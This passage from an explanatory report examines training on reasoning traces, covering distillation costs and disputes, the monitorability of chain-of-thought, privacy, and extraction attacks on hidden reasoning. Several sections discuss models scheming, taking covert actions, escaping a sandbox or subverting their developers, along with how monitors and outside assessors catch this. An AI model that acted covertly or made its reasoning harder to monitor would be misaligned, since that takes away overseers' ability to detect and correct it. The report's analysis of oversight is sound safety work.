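| Operations, for 72 billion parameters | 1.9 × 10¹⁹ | 7.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| Chip time | 13.4 hours | 29 minutes |
| Cost | $40 | $1.50 |

The reasoning makes the dataset 28 times as large, but one pass through it still costs only about $40. A developer would make several passes on many chips, with some waste, but the total would still be small. The storage cost is negligible.

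Producing the traces costs more than training on them. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the teacher's output would cost about $435, or $1,740 if only a quarter of the traces passed a check. Leaving the reasoning out of the training data doesn't reduce this cost, because the teacher still has to reason to reach its answers. But once a developer has paid for the traces, it can use them repeatedly. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this was the attraction for Chinese companies short of computing power, since they can get a great deal of use from one expensive query to an American model.

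Reinforcement learning takes far more compute. If they averaged 4,000 tokens each, the more than five million traces that R1-Zero generated during training would total about 21 billion tokens, nearly 500 times as many as in this dataset.

The larger expense comes when people use the model. A student model that has learned to write 4,000 tokens of reasoning before every answer will produce as much reasoning in its first 10,750 requests as the dataset contained. At a million requests a day, it would write 4 billion tokens a day, or 93 times the dataset's total. Cost is therefore a weak reason to leave reasoning text out of training, but a much better reason to train on shorter traces or let users switch the reasoning off.

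OpenAI found that a smaller model reasoning at length could come close to the abilities of a larger model reasoning briefly, and was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation and slightly lower ability a "monitorability tax", and expects that developers may have to accept it when they use models in higher-stakes settings.

### Stability, readability and rules

R1-Zero did well without a cold start, so the claim that a cold start makes reinforcement learning stable has weaker support. Readability is a better reason to use one, because users who see the raw reasoning text and anyone who monitors it must be able to follow it.

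Developers can also use reasoning text to teach a model to apply rules. Deliberative alignment, which does this, made covert actions much rarer in o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI cautions in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) that rare but serious failures remained, and that its results depend on being able to read and trust the models' reasoning. If training made the reasoning text less trustworthy, OpenAI would find it harder to tell whether that training had worked. Developers who teach good behaviour this way therefore have a particular reason to check that the text is still monitorable afterwards.

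### Monitorability and private data

Companies that restrict training on reasoning mostly do so to keep that reasoning useful for monitoring. Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from several competing laboratories, ask developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability, because it may be fragile. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said that its monitor would probably have caught the agents' activity in the attack on Hugging Face by reading their reasoning, if the monitor had been running.

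Good intentions may not be enough to keep models monitorable, because a company that makes sacrifices to do so can't be sure that its competitors will. Davies and Bearman hope that regular disclosure would help by giving each company evidence of what the others are doing and by making a decline in monitorability embarrassing. They concede that embarrassment has limits as a deterrent. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor than earlier models, and released it despite much criticism.

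Privacy gets less attention. Suppose a user pastes in a long email and asks when the meeting is. The model may copy names, a phone number and a remark about someone's illness into its reasoning, then answer "3 pm". A developer who checked only the answer before adding the trace to a training set would miss these private details, and a model trained on such traces could later repeat some of them.

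There is little published evidence on how often this happens. The nearest warning is about theft. Xakep's *В OpenAI заявляют, что прервали кампанию по дистилляции, связанную с Moonshot AI* (2026) reports that researchers from MATS Research, the ELLIS Institute Tübingen and the security company Snyk warned in August 2026 that attackers could extract private data from hidden reasoning. This shows that traces can contain private data, but not that models memorize it in training. The risk also depends on where the traces come from. Most of the datasets discussed so far come from models solving problems such as those set in competitions, where there is no user whose secrets the model could copy. Privacy is hardly a concern for mathematics, but it is a strong reason to keep traces of customers' conversations out of training, or at least to remove personal details from the reasoning as well as from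 the answer.

### Why customers see summaries

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all encrypt their models' raw reasoning so that customers can't read it. When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it said it had decided to hide the reasoning after weighing user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring it, as PC Gamer's *'Please halt this activity'* reports. Some users who asked the model about its reasoning received emails warning that they could lose access.

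Hiding the raw reasoning helps with monitoring because a company that shows users only a summary has less incentive to train the model to make its reasoning look presentable. Davies and Bearman also accept that raw reasoning sometimes contains dangerous information, and that rivals could train on it.

OpenAI now puts more emphasis on the risk that a rival's model could acquire its models' skills, including ones useful for cyberattacks or developing a pathogen, without their safeguards. Hiding the reasoning makes copying a model harder but doesn't prevent it, because the student models in OpenAI's study and in Kopiczko and colleagues' also learned a good deal from summaries and visible outputs.

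In November 2026, OpenAI reported that it now protects reasoning text much better. It tested its models with automated attacks that adapted to each model's responses. According to OKDIARIO, six models carried out the attacks. Asianet Newsable gives the attacks' average success rates against two kinds of target.

| Reasoning that the attack tried to recover | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra |
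|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

OpenAI recorded 16,000 suspicious requests over two days in July. If these had succeeded at the rates in the first row, the attackers would have obtained 8,640 traces under the old safeguards and 32 under the new ones. Li and colleagues substantially improved a student model's mathematics with 4,618 traces, so 8,640 would be enough to matter and 32 almost certainly wouldn't. However, real attackers may do better or worse than the automated ones in the test, which OpenAI designed and ran itself.

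### The dispute over distillation

Companies also restrict training on their models' outputs by contract. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid training a competing system without permission. Breaching these terms is not necessarily a crime. Reuters notes that distillation is not illegal and is common outside China too.

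In January 2025, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. In Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025), the company said only that it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled" its models.

The accusations have since become more detailed. The requests in July came from more than 4,000 users, and ANI's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI found related activity among more than 15,000. OpenAI attributed a core group of these accounts to people associated with Moonshot AI, but said it wasn't clear that everyone involved belonged to one operation. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI didn't say how many attempts succeeded. Anthropic separately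 accused Moonshot of sending it almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. In July, before either company published these findings, Moonshot denied that it made Kimi K3 by distillation.

By November, OpenAI was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. It attributed some of the activity to DeepSeek and to people linked to Moonshot.

Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation from American models had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry. Besides the dataset from o1, they describe a 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. In a 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery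 company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating AI agents.

These examples appear to rely on text that any customer could see. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning from the start, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o don't have a separate hidden trace. Better protection for hidden reasoning would therefore have done little to stop these projects. It would be a bigger obstacle for developers trying to match the newest reasoning models.

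The two governments disagree about how serious this is. When American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disputed this and credited advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Official Chinese policy encourages distillation in manufacturing but doesn't instruct companies to copy American models. According to one of Reuters' sources, Chinese developers have asked their regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of training data.

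Documents like these show that distillation is widespread, but not how much worse the resulting models would have been without it, so it would be hard to settle the argument about the gap from them. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

### Who can check the reasoning

Developers who hide reasoning text from rivals also hide it from customers. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that users pay for the reasoning tokens and need to read them when an agent is doing complicated work on its own. He grants that the reasoning isn't always reliable, but argues that it is often the first sign of a problem, so someone who can see it may be able to stop the agent before it does damage.

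OpenAI offers customers summaries of its models' reasoning and does much of the monitoring itself, now covering its most capable models in most internal and external settings. This monitoring could catch an agent trying to break out of its sandbox, but it is a less convincing answer to O'Shei, whose concern includes ordinary mistakes. If a customer's agent misunderstands which of two folders it should delete, its reasoning may not look suspicious to OpenAI, though the customer would spot the error at once. The summary may leave out the choice of folder, and the customer can't check the full reasoning.

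Outside researchers can't reproduce a company's scores for faithfulness or monitorability without the reasoning traces behind them. OpenAI has published datasets and code from its monitorability tests and encourages other developers to report their own results. This makes methods easier to compare, but some of the tests depend on private or restricted data. Davies and Bearman propose giving qualified outsiders access to raw reasoning while keeping it from the public. This would address most of the companies' stated objections, because a small number of vetted researchers are unlikely to train a rival model.

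OpenAI took a step towards this on 16 November 2026, when it signed agreements with four independent assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, they can receive model checkpoints, source code, training data and access to monitoring systems. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months. It will assess, among others, the claims that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions and that any reasoning behind such subversion would be detectable. Access to training data should also let Apollo examine things the indicators in Davies and Bearman's audit don't cover, such as what a model learned from its predecessors' traces.

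In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi describes the limits of this access. He welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.
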